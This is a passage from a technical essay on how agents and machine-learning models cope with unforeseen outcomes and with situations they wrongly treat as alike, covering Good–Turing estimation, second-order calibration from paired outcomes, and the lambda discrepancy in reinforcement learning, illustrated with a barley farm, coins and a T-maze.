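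Suppose she starts with odds of four to one that the right lever is the better one, and pulls it. Each win multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Wins and losses are equally common, so a typical pair of pulls multiplies the odds by 0.75. After about ten pulls the odds have fallen below one to one, so she moves to the left lever. Each win there cuts the odds in favour of the right lever by a third and each loss doubles them, so a typical pair of pulls raises them by a third. She soon returns to the right lever, and Halpern and colleagues prove that she will keep switching forever.

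Switching doesn't reduce her chance of winning here, because the levers are equally good. But if she also had a safe lever that she knew won 60% of the time, she would never choose it, because whatever odds she assigned, she would expect the better of the other two to win at least 62.5% of the time. She would therefore keep winning only half the time.

She cannot rule out either model from any single pull, because both allow for wins and losses. Updating compares the two models only with each other, so evidence against one counts as evidence for the other. Yet the whole record fits neither. If she has pulled each lever a hundred times and won half the time on both, then under either model, the chance of so few wins on the supposedly better lever is less than one in a million.

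An alarm that sounds only when an observation has zero probability will therefore never sound in a model that gives every observation some probability. Many trained systems are like this. A neural network that predicts one of several outcomes usually converts its internal scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every listed outcome a probability above zero. If the sprayer's controller gives a bad harvest a probability of 10%, ten bad harvests in a row have one chance in ten billion, which is still not zero. A useful alarm would have to respond to improbable observations, and someone would have to choose the probability below which it sounds.

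An outcome missing from the list, such as the closed field, could still be inexplicable in this strict sense, but only if it reaches the model in a recognisable form. If the harvest log has only two boxes and a clerk ticks "bad", the log records the closed field as an ordinary bad harvest.

### What a possible surprise is worth

The governor and the tribe are certain that the truth lies among the models they are considering. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who doubts this. She cannot list the models she is missing, but for each action a she has a probability ξ(a) that it will produce something inexplicable. She also has a value v\*, her best guess at what her whole future would be worth after such a surprise. She then ranks actions by

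VAL\*(a, μ, ξ) = ξ(a) v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) E[UTIL(a) + δ max VAL\*(b, μ′, ξ′)].

The expectation E is over the models she considers, weighted by her beliefs μ, and over chance. UTIL(a) is the immediate payoff. The maximum is over her possible next actions b. μ′ and ξ′ are her beliefs and surprise probabilities, updated on what she saw. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less.

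To see how ξ affects the choice, we can ignore the future and suppose that the governor correctly values a surprise at −5 and thinks only the bounty could surprise him. The bounty is then worth −5ξ − (1 − ξ), which is below −2, the value of doing nothing, only when ξ is above a quarter. A governor who put the chance of a surprise at 20% would still offer the bounty.

The tribe needs even more doubt before skipping the ritual is worthwhile. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10, performing the ritual subtracts 1, and δ is 0.9. Performing the ritual for ever is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9), or 90. If they skip it once and the sun doesn't rise, they lose a sunrise, go back to the ritual and have 0.9 × 90, or 81. If the sun rises anyway, they can give up the ritual and have 100. So even if they guess v\* correctly and think that the ritual itself cannot surprise them, skipping it is worthwhile only if 100ξ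 + 81(1 − ξ) is more than 90, which requires ξ to be above 47%. This fits a remark by Halpern and colleagues that novelty attracts such an agent only when her familiar options are poor, so people who are doing fairly well under a false belief have little reason to test it.

The agent with the levers gains nothing from ξ, however large she makes it, because her models allow for both wins and losses, so neither will ever count as the surprise. Another weakness of the formula is that v\* is the same for every action. A farmer would presumably expect a worse surprise from a new pesticide than from a new variety of barley.

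### Searching for actions nobody has thought of

So far the agent has known what she could do but been unsure of the results. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study an agent who is unaware of some useful actions. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward.

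The model also includes a special action, explore, which leaves the agent where she is but may make her aware of an action she had not thought of. In chess, exploring would correspond to thinking, and for a robot, to trying new sequences of movements. The discovery probability D(j,t) is the chance that the t-th attempt succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. It can rise with t, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has less surface left to try after each attempt. It can also fall, as when a mathematician searches for a proof and comes to doubt that there is one.

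Persistence is not always enough. Suppose that there is exactly one undiscovered action, that it is better than the one the agent is using, and that she knows both of these facts. Let D(1,t) be 1/(t+1)². The chance that attempt t fails is

1 − 1/(t+1)² = t/(t+1) × (t+2)/(t+1).

The chance that all attempts up to t fail is the product of these chances, which simplifies to (t+2)/(2(t+1)). This is always more than one half, so the chance that she ever finds the better action stays below 50%, however long she explores. If the discovery probability is 1/(t+1) instead, the chance that every attempt fails is 1/(t+1), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

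| Attempts | Chance of success so far if D = 1/(t+1)² | Chance of success so far if D = 1/(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 45.5% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 49.95% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ in whether the discovery probabilities have a finite sum. The series 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … has a finite total, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Halpern and colleagues prove that this distinction matters in general, with a slight change when there is only one state. If ΣD(1,t) is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee nearly the best possible reward. If the sum diverges, their algorithm, URMAX, achieves nearly the best possible reward with probability arbitrarily close to one. How long this takes depends on how fast the sum diverges. A sum that grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts is enough for learning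 in polynomial time, but one that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm can require exponential time.

URMAX treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, so it keeps trying such actions until it has measured them. It treats exploring the same way, up to a fixed number of attempts in each state. After that it assigns exploring a reward of minus infinity and never explores there again. The limit is the smallest number of attempts whose discovery probabilities add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is now the tolerated chance of failure. With one state, a tolerance of 5% and a constant discovery probability of 1%, the limit is 439 attempts. The agent stops exploring because it would probably have found any missing action by then, but it never learns that its list of actions is complete.

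That inference assumes that an undiscovered action is easier to find when there are more of them. Halpern and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, in which attempt t succeeds with probability 1/(t+j) when j actions are hidden. If 9t actions were hidden, the first t attempts would all fail with a probability of 90%. Without an upper limit on the number of hidden actions, no number of failures would justify stopping.

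The model does not cover the sprayer's problem with bees. In the model, the agent has undiscovered actions and learns the reward of each by trying it. The sprayer's controller already knows both of its actions, but its reward never includes the loss of the bees. Halpern and colleagues also say that unknown states cause no major problems, because an agent that arrives in a new state can apply standard techniques there. This assumes that the agent recognises the state as new. A controller that puts fields with and without flowering clover into one class would treat the new state as the old one and add the visit to the old one's count.

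### Estimating the chance of something new

These models take both ξ and D as inputs. Halpern, Rong and Saxena give a case in which D is easy to calculate. A program learning to fly a helicopter picks at random from a finite set of control settings, so it has a constant chance of hitting on a useful one. But in that case somebody has already listed the settings. Without such a list, the best-known method is to count how often new things have turned up.

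Suppose an agronomist has 50 reports of crop damage. The reported cause is fungus in 20, aphids in 15, hail in 8 and frost in 3, and each of the other four reports gives a cause that appears in no other report. The observed frequencies leave no probability for a new cause, because they divide the full 100% among the causes already seen. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next report will give a new cause as the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once, here 4/50, or 8%.

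The reason is that four of the 50 reports have a cause that none of the other 49 has, so 8% of the reports would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. More generally, a cause with probability p appears exactly once in n reports with probability np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all causes and dividing by n gives Σp(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the causes still unseen after n − 1 reports. As an estimate for n reports, it is therefore slightly too high on average.

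The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it mostly to Alan Turing, who had devised it while working on the Enigma cipher. Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good forgot the details, and the demonstration is now lost, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

The eight per cent estimate is rough. *NOVA* (2026), an analysis of how far AI systems can generate new knowledge, gives the typical error as of order 1/√N for N observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 14 percentage points for 50 reports, which is larger than the estimate, and about one point for 10,000.

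The estimate also needs independent observations from a source that does not change. Suppose each new cause of damage produced exactly two reports in a row before the next cause appeared. After any even number of reports, no cause would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even though the next report would be certain to bring a new cause. *Just Wing It* (2024) deals with milder dependence, where each observation depends on the one before, and cites conditions under which Good–Turing still works.

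The requirement that the source stay the same is harder to meet for anyone who acts, because acting can change the source. In *NOVA*, the estimate applies only to the current version of the AI generator, because a changed generator is a different source. A farmer who switches sprays also changes her source. The tribe's records cover thousands of sunrises, all after a ritual. Good–Turing gives a zero chance of a surprise, which is correct, but it applies only to mornings after the ritual. ξ, however, is a separate number for each action, and it matters most for actions nobody has tried.

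Without data, one can still start from a judgement and revise it systematically. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a family of rules for doing so. After T observations of k different kinds, the probability that the next is of a new kind is

(αk + θ)/(T + θ).

The number θ reflects how strongly the person expects novelty at the start, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) reflects how much past novelties lead her to expect more. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. The choice of α matters a great deal, as three possible records of 50 reports show.

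| Record | Good–Turing | De Morgan | α = 0.5, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 have the same cause | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 8 causes, 4 of them seen once | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| All 50 have different causes | 100% | 2% | 51% |

De Morgan's rule ignores how varied the past has been, which is hard to defend once there are 50 reports. Its advantage over Good–Turing is that its estimate never reaches zero. The estimate falls roughly as 1/T, but the sum of such terms grows without limit, so someone who follows the rule is certain that something new will turn up eventually.

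Schipper shows how to read θ off a person's bets when α is zero. After one observation, she might be willing to pay 25 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the next observation is of a different kind. If she values money in proportion to its amount, then θ/(1 + θ) is a quarter and θ is one third. The bet needs no description of what the new kind might be. The rules assume that each observation comes about in the same way, so only the number of times each kind has appeared matters, not the order. θ is still her opinion, and only later observations can show whether it was sensible.

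All these methods assume that someone can tell whether two observations are of the same kind. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, relaxes this a little by replacing identity with similarity, and estimates how likely the next observation is to resemble some value that has appeared exactly k times. Yi proves that a leave-one-out estimate, which removes observations one at a time as above, has a worst-case error of the same order as in the classical case, even when the groups of similar values overlap. But someone still has to decide in advance what counts as similar.

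The sprayer's controller also has a fixed set of kinds, "good harvest" and "bad harvest". After 45 good harvests and 5 bad ones, neither kind has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next season will bring a new kind is zero. Yet if the controller used spray A throughout and the clover was in flower half the time, bees died in about 25 of those 50 seasons.

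## Statistical tests for cases that a model wrongly treats as the same

A farm controller may put fields with and without flowering clover into one class. If the two kinds of field lead to different recorded outcomes, the controller's records contain evidence that the class is mixed, even if it has no variable for clover. This evidence is easy to miss because a mixture of different cases looks much like random variation.

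In a simple example of the problem, a program predicts flips of coins from a large bag, one flip per coin, and cannot tell the coins apart. Half the flips it records are heads, so it predicts heads with a probability of 50%. This is right if all the coins are fair. If instead half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points for every coin, but the record of single flips would look the same.

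Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know about the process. With fair coins, all of the program's uncertainty is aleatoric. With the mixed bag, much of it is epistemic, because someone who knew which coin was which could predict far better.

### Why ordinary uncertainty estimates miss merged cases

A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is a deep ensemble. Engineers train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points, and each network outputs a forecast and an estimate of the noise around it. The variance of the combined prediction is then a sum of two terms:

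total variance = average of the noise estimates + variance of the forecasts.

Engineers interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty. But the second term is zero whenever the networks agree, and networks that miss the same distinction usually agree. If ten networks cannot distinguish between the coins, they will all predict 50%, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be zero.

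*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that this flaw is general. A prediction's expected error comes from chance, variance and bias. Variance is how much the prediction would change with different training data or a different random start. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. Bias comes from a lack of knowledge, so it should count as epistemic uncertainty, but disagreement between networks measures only variance.

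The bias then inflates the noise estimate. A network learns how noisy the data are from the size of its own errors. If its forecast is off by b and the true noise has variance σ², its squared errors average σ² + b², and it learns that sum as the noise variance.

Their example is a curve with a difficult half and an easy half:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, where the noise has variance x⁴.

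Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve goes through more than seven full waves with hardly any noise. At x = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. From 0.4 to 1 the curve falls smoothly and the noise is large. The ensemble smoothed over the waves on the left, and its forecasts there were badly wrong. Yet it estimated substantial noise and low epistemic uncertainty in that region. Anyone relying on those estimates would wrongly conclude that a better model could not improve the forecasts on the left, where it would help most.

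Jiménez and colleagues also found that ensembles miss part of the variance because all the networks learn from the same data. When they trained ten networks on each of 20 freshly drawn data sets, the forecasts varied more than the ensemble had indicated. Measuring this extra variance would not help with the coins, because two hundred networks that cannot distinguish them agree as closely as ten.

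They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The check on held-out data could mislead on the left of the curve, where errors on new data would be about as large as the network's noise estimate, so the total would look right. Measuring twice at the same x would be more informative, because the two readings would differ by only about a hundredth, while the network predicts a wide scatter.

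Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that such estimates "locally can" be trusted if the model meets a condition called epistemic calibration. This condition requires that, among all inputs that receive the same set of predictions from an ensemble's members, the outcome occurs as often as the members predict on average. The ensemble's variance then equals the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the observed frequency.

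This condition can expose faults that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 50% for two equally large groups of inputs, but its members agree on the first group and disagree on the second. If the outcome occurs 40% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, the ensemble passes the ordinary check because the two errors cancel, but it does not meet Hoarau's condition.

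It does not expose the merged coins, though. Ten networks that all predict a 50% chance of heads satisfy the condition with a variance of zero, because half the flips are heads. If five predicted 30% and five predicted 70%, they would also satisfy it, with a variance of 0.04, because the condition checks only the average prediction in each group, not the spread around it. Hoarau acknowledges comparing predictions with the average frequency in a group, whereas Jiménez and colleagues compare them with the true probability for each input. The second comparison is what matters for merged cases, so the original argument still holds.

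### Predicting two outcomes at once

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, solve the coin problem by collecting two independent outcomes for each input. Their definitions use the grouping function Φ, which maps each input x to its class. A predictor is calibrated in the ordinary, first-order sense if there is a grouping function for which its prediction is always the average true probability in the class:

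p̂(y|x) = E[p(y|X) | Φ(X) = Φ(x)].

Here p is the true probability of outcome y, p̂ is the predicted probability, and the average is over all inputs X in the same class as x. A predictor can meet this definition by putting every input in one class and always predicting the overall average.

One way to look for a mixed class is to split it by a recorded feature, such as weight. If heavy coins land heads more often than light ones, the class is mixed. But if the split shows no difference, the coins may still differ in some way that nobody recorded.

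Second-order calibration also requires the model to report the variance of the true probabilities within each class and, where there are more than two outcomes, their covariances. The correct variance is zero for the bag of fair coins. For the mixed bag it is 0.4², or 0.16, because each coin's true probability is 0.4 away from the average. One flip per coin is not enough to determine this variance, because nobody observes a coin's true probability.

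Flipping each coin twice does reveal it.

| Two flips of the same coin | All coins fair | Half 90% heads, half 10% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |

In the mixed bag, a coin of the first kind gives two heads with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and a coin of the second kind with probability 0.1² = 0.01, which average to 0.41. If the coins did not differ, the probability would be 0.5² = 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of p, a coin's probability of heads. This works for any mixture, because the probability of two heads is the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average of p leaves the variance.

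Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is first-order calibrated at predicting pairs of outcomes, then the single-outcome predictions and covariances derived from it are second-order calibrated. They also prove the converse, and show that each second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. Engineers can therefore use ordinary training methods and change only the data.

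The word "cheat" in the title refers to what happens when the model sees one outcome before predicting the other. In the mixed bag, a first flip of heads raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. A model that already knew the coin would gain nothing from the first flip. The variance can be calculated from this change:

variance = p̂(y) × (p̂(y | first outcome was y) − p̂(y)) = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16.

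The model needs pairs only during training. Afterwards, it can treat its own guess as a real first outcome and measure how much its prediction changes.

If a calibrated model reports a small variance for a set of inputs, most of its predictions for them are guaranteed to be close to the true probabilities. For example, if the variance is 0.0001, the true probability is within 0.045 of the prediction for at least 95% of the inputs. Rina Barber showed in 2020 that, with only one outcome per input, no method can give such a guarantee in general without assumptions about the process.

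The amount of data needed depends on how different the merged cases are. In 100 pairs from the mixed bag, the two flips would match about 82 times, compared with about 50 for fair coins. If the coins landed heads 55% and 45% of the time instead, the two flips would match in 50.5% of pairs. The excess over 50% would reach twice its standard error after about 40,000 pairs.

### How well pair prediction works

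Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each of ten labels. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should separate pictures that people find ambiguous from pictures that the model has not learned to recognise. Because each picture had so many labels, they could compare each method's predicted error with its actual error. They also made a harder version, with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each picture.

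| Method | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, best network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate of that error did not change. The best pair predictor's estimate was about right on both versions, and it named the objects as accurately as the ensemble did, at 94.9%.

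In the second test, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to answer requests for information about a given digit of π. The training answers were variously worded true statements about the digit, such as that it is even or how it is spelled. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. For each answer, they calculated a confidence score by dividing the probability the model gave the answer before seeing it as a first answer by the probability it gave afterwards. The score is 1 if seeing the answer makes no difference.

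For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the statement that the digit is spelled "seven" scored 0.09 and the statement that it is even scored 0.53. These are close to one tenth and one half, the chances that the statements would be true of a random digit. The theory predicts that the fraction of false statements is at most one minus the average score, and this usually held for the 120 answers sampled for each of the first 3,000 digits. Filtering answers by this score removed false statements at least as well as the other common methods tested. The score sometimes failed badly on malformed answers, reaching about 10,000 when the maximum should be 1.

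The third test is the closest to the sprayer's situation, because the model lacked information that mattered. In a grid world called Frozen Lake, one patch of the lake is unsafe, and its position changes from episode to episode. Expert demonstrators always knew where the patch was and walked around it, but the 85-million-parameter model was shown its position only half the time. Simply imitating the experts would have led the model to cross the lake at random when the patch was hidden. Johnson and colleagues trained it on pairs of demonstrations with the patch in the same place, and rejected any path whose score differed from 1 by more than 0.05. The remaining paths crossed the lake as the experts' did when the patch was visible, and went around the lake when it was hidden, even though the training data contained no accidents.

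This worked because both demonstrations in a pair shared the hidden fact. If the unsafe patch had moved to a random place between demonstrations, the first would have contained no information about its new location, and the score would not have revealed the omission. So whoever collects the pairs decides which omissions the test can find, perhaps without realising it.

Suppose someone on the barley farm records whether the bees survive in two hives beside each sprayed field. After spray A, both colonies die if the clover is in flower, and both live if it is not. If the clover is in flower half the time, each colony dies in half the records. Both die together in half the records too, rather than the quarter expected if their deaths were independent. The variance is 0.25, the largest possible, so the controller could detect that it was treating different fields as the same. Comparing one hive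 this year with one hive next year would not reveal this if the flowering in the two years was unrelated.

The outcomes must also be independent of each other once the true situation is fixed. If a disease spread from one hive to the other, the deaths would match even if the fields were all alike, and the test would raise a false alarm. The same would happen if two people copied each other's labels. Independent pairs are easy to get when the outcomes are people's answers, but a field has only one harvest per season, so the nearest substitute would be two plots in the same field.

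Two later papers extend the method. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) generalises it from two outcomes per input to any number k. Pairs determine only the mean and variance of the merged probabilities, and quite different mixtures can share both. For example, if 39% of the coins have two heads and the rest land heads 18% of the time, pairs of flips look almost exactly the same as pairs from the original mixed bag. But three flips of the same coin all land heads about 39% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the original bag. As k grows, the outcomes determine the whole mixture.

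Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, show how to correct a model after training. They add a little random noise to its outputs, then use a set of pairs to estimate, for each output, how often the outcome occurs and how often it occurs twice. If an ensemble gave the mixed coins a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0, the correction would change the variance to about 0.16. The error in estimating how badly a model is calibrated shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, and Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in this setting. The corrected model's variance reflects how much the coins differ, but the model still puts them in one class and predicts 50% for each.

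Pair prediction can therefore identify the inputs for which the model is averaging over different cases and measure how far apart those cases are. It cannot show the farmer what the model leaves out, because two hives that die together would look the same whether the cause was clover, a neighbour's pesticide or a cold night.

### Comparing two estimates of the same future

A system that acts over time can sometimes find merged cases without repeating anything, by checking whether its past helps to predict its future. The standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes that it does not. A representation has the Markov property if the current representation z and action a are enough to predict the next representation and reward r, so that the earlier history adds nothing:

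Pr(z_next, r | z, a) = Pr(z_next, r | z, a, and everything before).

If the agent treats two situations with different futures as the same, the property can fail, because something the agent saw earlier may show which situation it is in.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a measurement. It uses the value of an observation, which is the total reward the agent can expect after it. There are two standard ways to estimate this value. The Monte Carlo method averages the total rewards that followed the observation. Temporal-difference learning adds the next reward to the agent's current estimate for the next observation. The second method assumes the Markov property, meaning that the next observation contains everything relevant to what follows.

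A setting called λ blends the two. Let g₁ be the estimate that uses one actual reward and then the agent's own value estimate, g₂ the one that uses two actual rewards, and so on. The blended estimate is the average of

(1 − λ)(g₁ + λg₂ + λ²g₃ + …).

TD(λ) is pure temporal-difference learning when λ = 0, and it approaches the Monte Carlo estimate as λ approaches 1. The lambda discrepancy is the overall size of the difference between the value estimates for two settings of λ.

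Their main example is the T-maze. An agent starts on a blue or a red square, walks down a corridor, and turns up or down at a junction. The colour of the first square shows which turn is correct, but the corridor and the junction look the same whatever the colour. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong turn gives −0.1. Suppose blue means up, and the agent always turns up. Without discounting for delay, the estimates are as follows.

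| Observation | Monte Carlo | Temporal difference |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 4 | 1.95 |
| Red square | −0.1 | 1.95 |
| Corridor | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Junction | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The agent always earns 4 after a blue square, so the Monte Carlo estimate there is 4. The temporal-difference estimate for that square is based on the value of the junction, where blue and red runs look the same and turning up earns (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95 on average. The two methods therefore differ by 2.05 on the coloured squares. They agree at the junction, where the agent needs the missing information, so an engineer who looked for the fault where the estimates disagree would start several steps too early.

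The size of the discrepancy also depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent turns up with probability u, the discrepancy on the blue square is 4.1 × (u − ½). It is zero when the agent turns up exactly half the time, because the average reward is then the same after blue as after red, and 0.041 when the agent turns up 51% of the time.

Two theorems generalise this. The first concerns agents that choose their actions from the current observation alone. If any way of behaving produces a discrepancy, then almost every way does, and an agent that picks its behaviour at random from a continuous range has probability zero of picking an exception. In the T-maze, u = ½ is such an exception. The proof uses the fact that the discrepancy is an analytic function (a special kind of smooth function), which must be zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

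By the second theorem, the part of the calculation that depends on λ is the same for two different values of λ exactly when each observation can come from only one hidden state. An agent that merges no states therefore has a discrepancy of zero however it behaves. A discrepancy of zero does not prove that the agent merges no states, because the effects of merged states can cancel out later in the calculation.

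### Missing information with no signal

Allen and colleagues give an example of such cancelling, called the parity check. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction where it must go up or down. All four colour combinations are equally likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

| Colours seen | Reward for up | Reward for down |
|---|---|---|
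| Red, then pink | 1 | −1 |
| Red, then cyan | −1 | 1 |
| Blue, then pink | −1 | 1 |
| Blue, then cyan | 1 | −1 |

An agent that remembers both colours can win every time, but knowing only one colour doesn't help. Going up wins half the time and loses half the time after any one of red, blue, pink or cyan. Both methods therefore give every observation a value of zero, whatever the agent does, so the discrepancy between them is zero even though the agent lacks the information it needs.

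The remedy is to add a small random memory. Suppose the agent always goes up, and its one-bit memory happens to record whether the first colour was red. When it sees pink with the bit set, it always earns 1, so the Monte Carlo value is 1. The temporal-difference estimate is 0 because it depends on the value at the junction with the bit set, where red-pink and red-cyan runs look the same. Allen and colleagues found that almost any random one-bit memory produced a discrepancy between the two estimates. If an environment really has the Markov property, an added memory makes no difference, so this is safe to try.

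They consider such environments rare because small changes, such as making one starting combination more likely, also break the symmetry. But a nearly symmetrical environment has a discrepancy near zero, which an agent with limited experience could not distinguish from estimation error.

A different kind of merging cannot be detected even with added memory. If the hidden states always occur in the same proportions, whatever happened before, no history can tell them apart. Allen and colleagues prove that the agent's problem is then equivalent to one with nothing hidden. Treating the states as the same is correct from the agent's point of view, but they may still differ in ways that would matter to someone with a better sensor. If clover flowered at random from day to day, and nothing in the records predicted it, the lambda discrepancy would be zero. Comparing pairs of hives would still reveal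 the missing information, because two hives beside the same field on the same day would die or survive together. Pairs would also reveal it in the parity check, if the agent could run twice from the same hidden start.

The lambda discrepancy can reveal merged cases only if their rewards differ. Suppose the controller's camera photographs the clover in May but not on the day of spraying in June, and the controller always uses spray A. If the farm has to pay 30 for dead bees in July, then leaving the harvest aside, the Monte Carlo value is −30 for a May picture with clover and 0 for one without. If half the May pictures show clover, the temporal-difference estimate is −15 for both, and this disagreement shows that the controller has merged two kinds of June day. If the farm pays nothing, all the estimates are 0 and the test cannot detect the merging, because the bees' deaths never affect the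 reward.

This test, too, can at best show that the agent's representation omits something from the agent's past that affects its rewards, and roughly which observations are involved. It does not identify the missing fact.

### Training agents to reduce the discrepancy

An agent may be able to repair the omission without being told what is missing, by learning a memory that reduces the discrepancy. Allen and colleagues first tried this on small textbook problems, where they could calculate the discrepancy exactly. Training memories this way allowed agents to earn more reward. In the parity check, an agent with a trained memory improved, while one without memory did no better than chance.

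Allen and colleagues then used four large problems: the game Battleship, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent senses only its surroundings, and two sizes of RockSample, where a rover has to test rocks with an unreliable sensor and collect them. The basic agent was a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. They gave it two value estimates with different settings of λ and penalised it for the squared difference between the estimates. Over 30 runs, the penalised agents learned faster and ended with significantly higher rewards than ordinary recurrent agents on all four problems. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. Agents with two value estimates but no penalty did not do as well, so the benefit seems to come from the penalty.

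Training an agent to reduce the discrepancy makes it a less reliable sign that the agent is missing something, because the agent can lower it without finding what it was missing. In the T-maze, an agent can remove the discrepancy by ignoring the colour of the first square, because both methods then give 1.95 everywhere. Allen and colleagues also trained their agents to earn rewards, which discourages this kind of forgetting, and the higher scores suggest that the agents mostly remembered more.

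In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a wider range of problems, including mazes and robot control from images. They compared it with an ordinary recurrent agent and with a transformer, which looks back over a window of past inputs. All three did better than agents without memory but worse than agents that received more of the hidden information.

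Tao and colleagues also show why higher rewards are weak evidence that an agent has recovered hidden information. In some standard robot-control tasks, recurrent agents that could not observe velocities scored higher than memoryless agents that could observe everything, so the type of network evidently mattered more than the missing information. Their benchmark includes only problems in which extra information is known to help, which makes improvements easier to interpret. But it measures how well agents perform, not how often the discrepancy correctly indicates an omission.

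Adding memory does not always fix the problem, either. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. A good policy is available, and the agent's value function can describe it, but the agent learns a much worse one. The agent cannot trace some of the variation it sees to its hidden cause, which distorts its value estimates and therefore its policy. Giving the agent a memory of past observations did not help, but changing how far it looks ahead before relying on its own value estimates did, and λ also controls this. So a system could detect that it has merged different cases, add memory as the obvious remedy, and still learn badly.

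### Outcomes that never enter the records

Both tests compare recorded outcomes, so neither can detect a difference in an outcome that nobody records. The clover does not change the odds of a good harvest, so even a million pairs of harvests would show no excess of matches. The tests also provide little information about inputs unlike any in the data, since they can only compare cases that have occurred.

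A missing outcome can leave a trace if the records list it as a different outcome. Suppose that inspectors close 10% of fields, that the clerk ticks "bad" for each closed field, and that on the other fields each of two plots independently has a 10% chance of a bad harvest. A single plot then has a recorded bad harvest 19% of the time. If the fields were all alike, both plots would be bad in 0.19², or 3.6%, of cases, but the records would show 10.9%. Pair prediction would correctly detect that the controller is merging different kinds of field. It would give the same result if a tenth of the fields had poor soil, so it could not reveal that some of the barley was never cut. If the clerk left the closed fields out of the log, pair prediction would detect nothing.

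## Why neural networks can miss what is new to them

The tests for merged cases reveal little about an input of a new kind, such as the first picture of a beehive given to a camera system trained only on pictures of barley. Researchers call the search for such inputs novelty detection. A network can miss them because it computes its novelty score from features it learned for another purpose, and those features may not respond to what is new. This can happen even though novelty detection looks like the easier problem, since nobody has to record an outcome and the input alone might show that it is new.

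Open-set recognition is novelty detection for classifiers. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, while an open-set classifier can also label an input "unknown". *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), a paper on detecting crop disease with an electronic nose, describes the usual construction. The system computes a novelty score s(x) for each input x. If the score is above a threshold τ, the system labels the input "unknown", and otherwise it assigns the most probable known class. Out-of-distribution detection also covers familiar things that look different, such as barley in fog. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) treat open-set recognition as a special case of it in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*.

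A common measure of a novelty score is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Statisticians traditionally look for novelties among outliers. If a program has petal lengths for two species of iris, versicolor and virginica, a setosa flower will stand out because its petals are much shorter. This works because somebody chose to measure petals. A neural network instead learns its own features, and training rewards only those that help tell the known classes apart.

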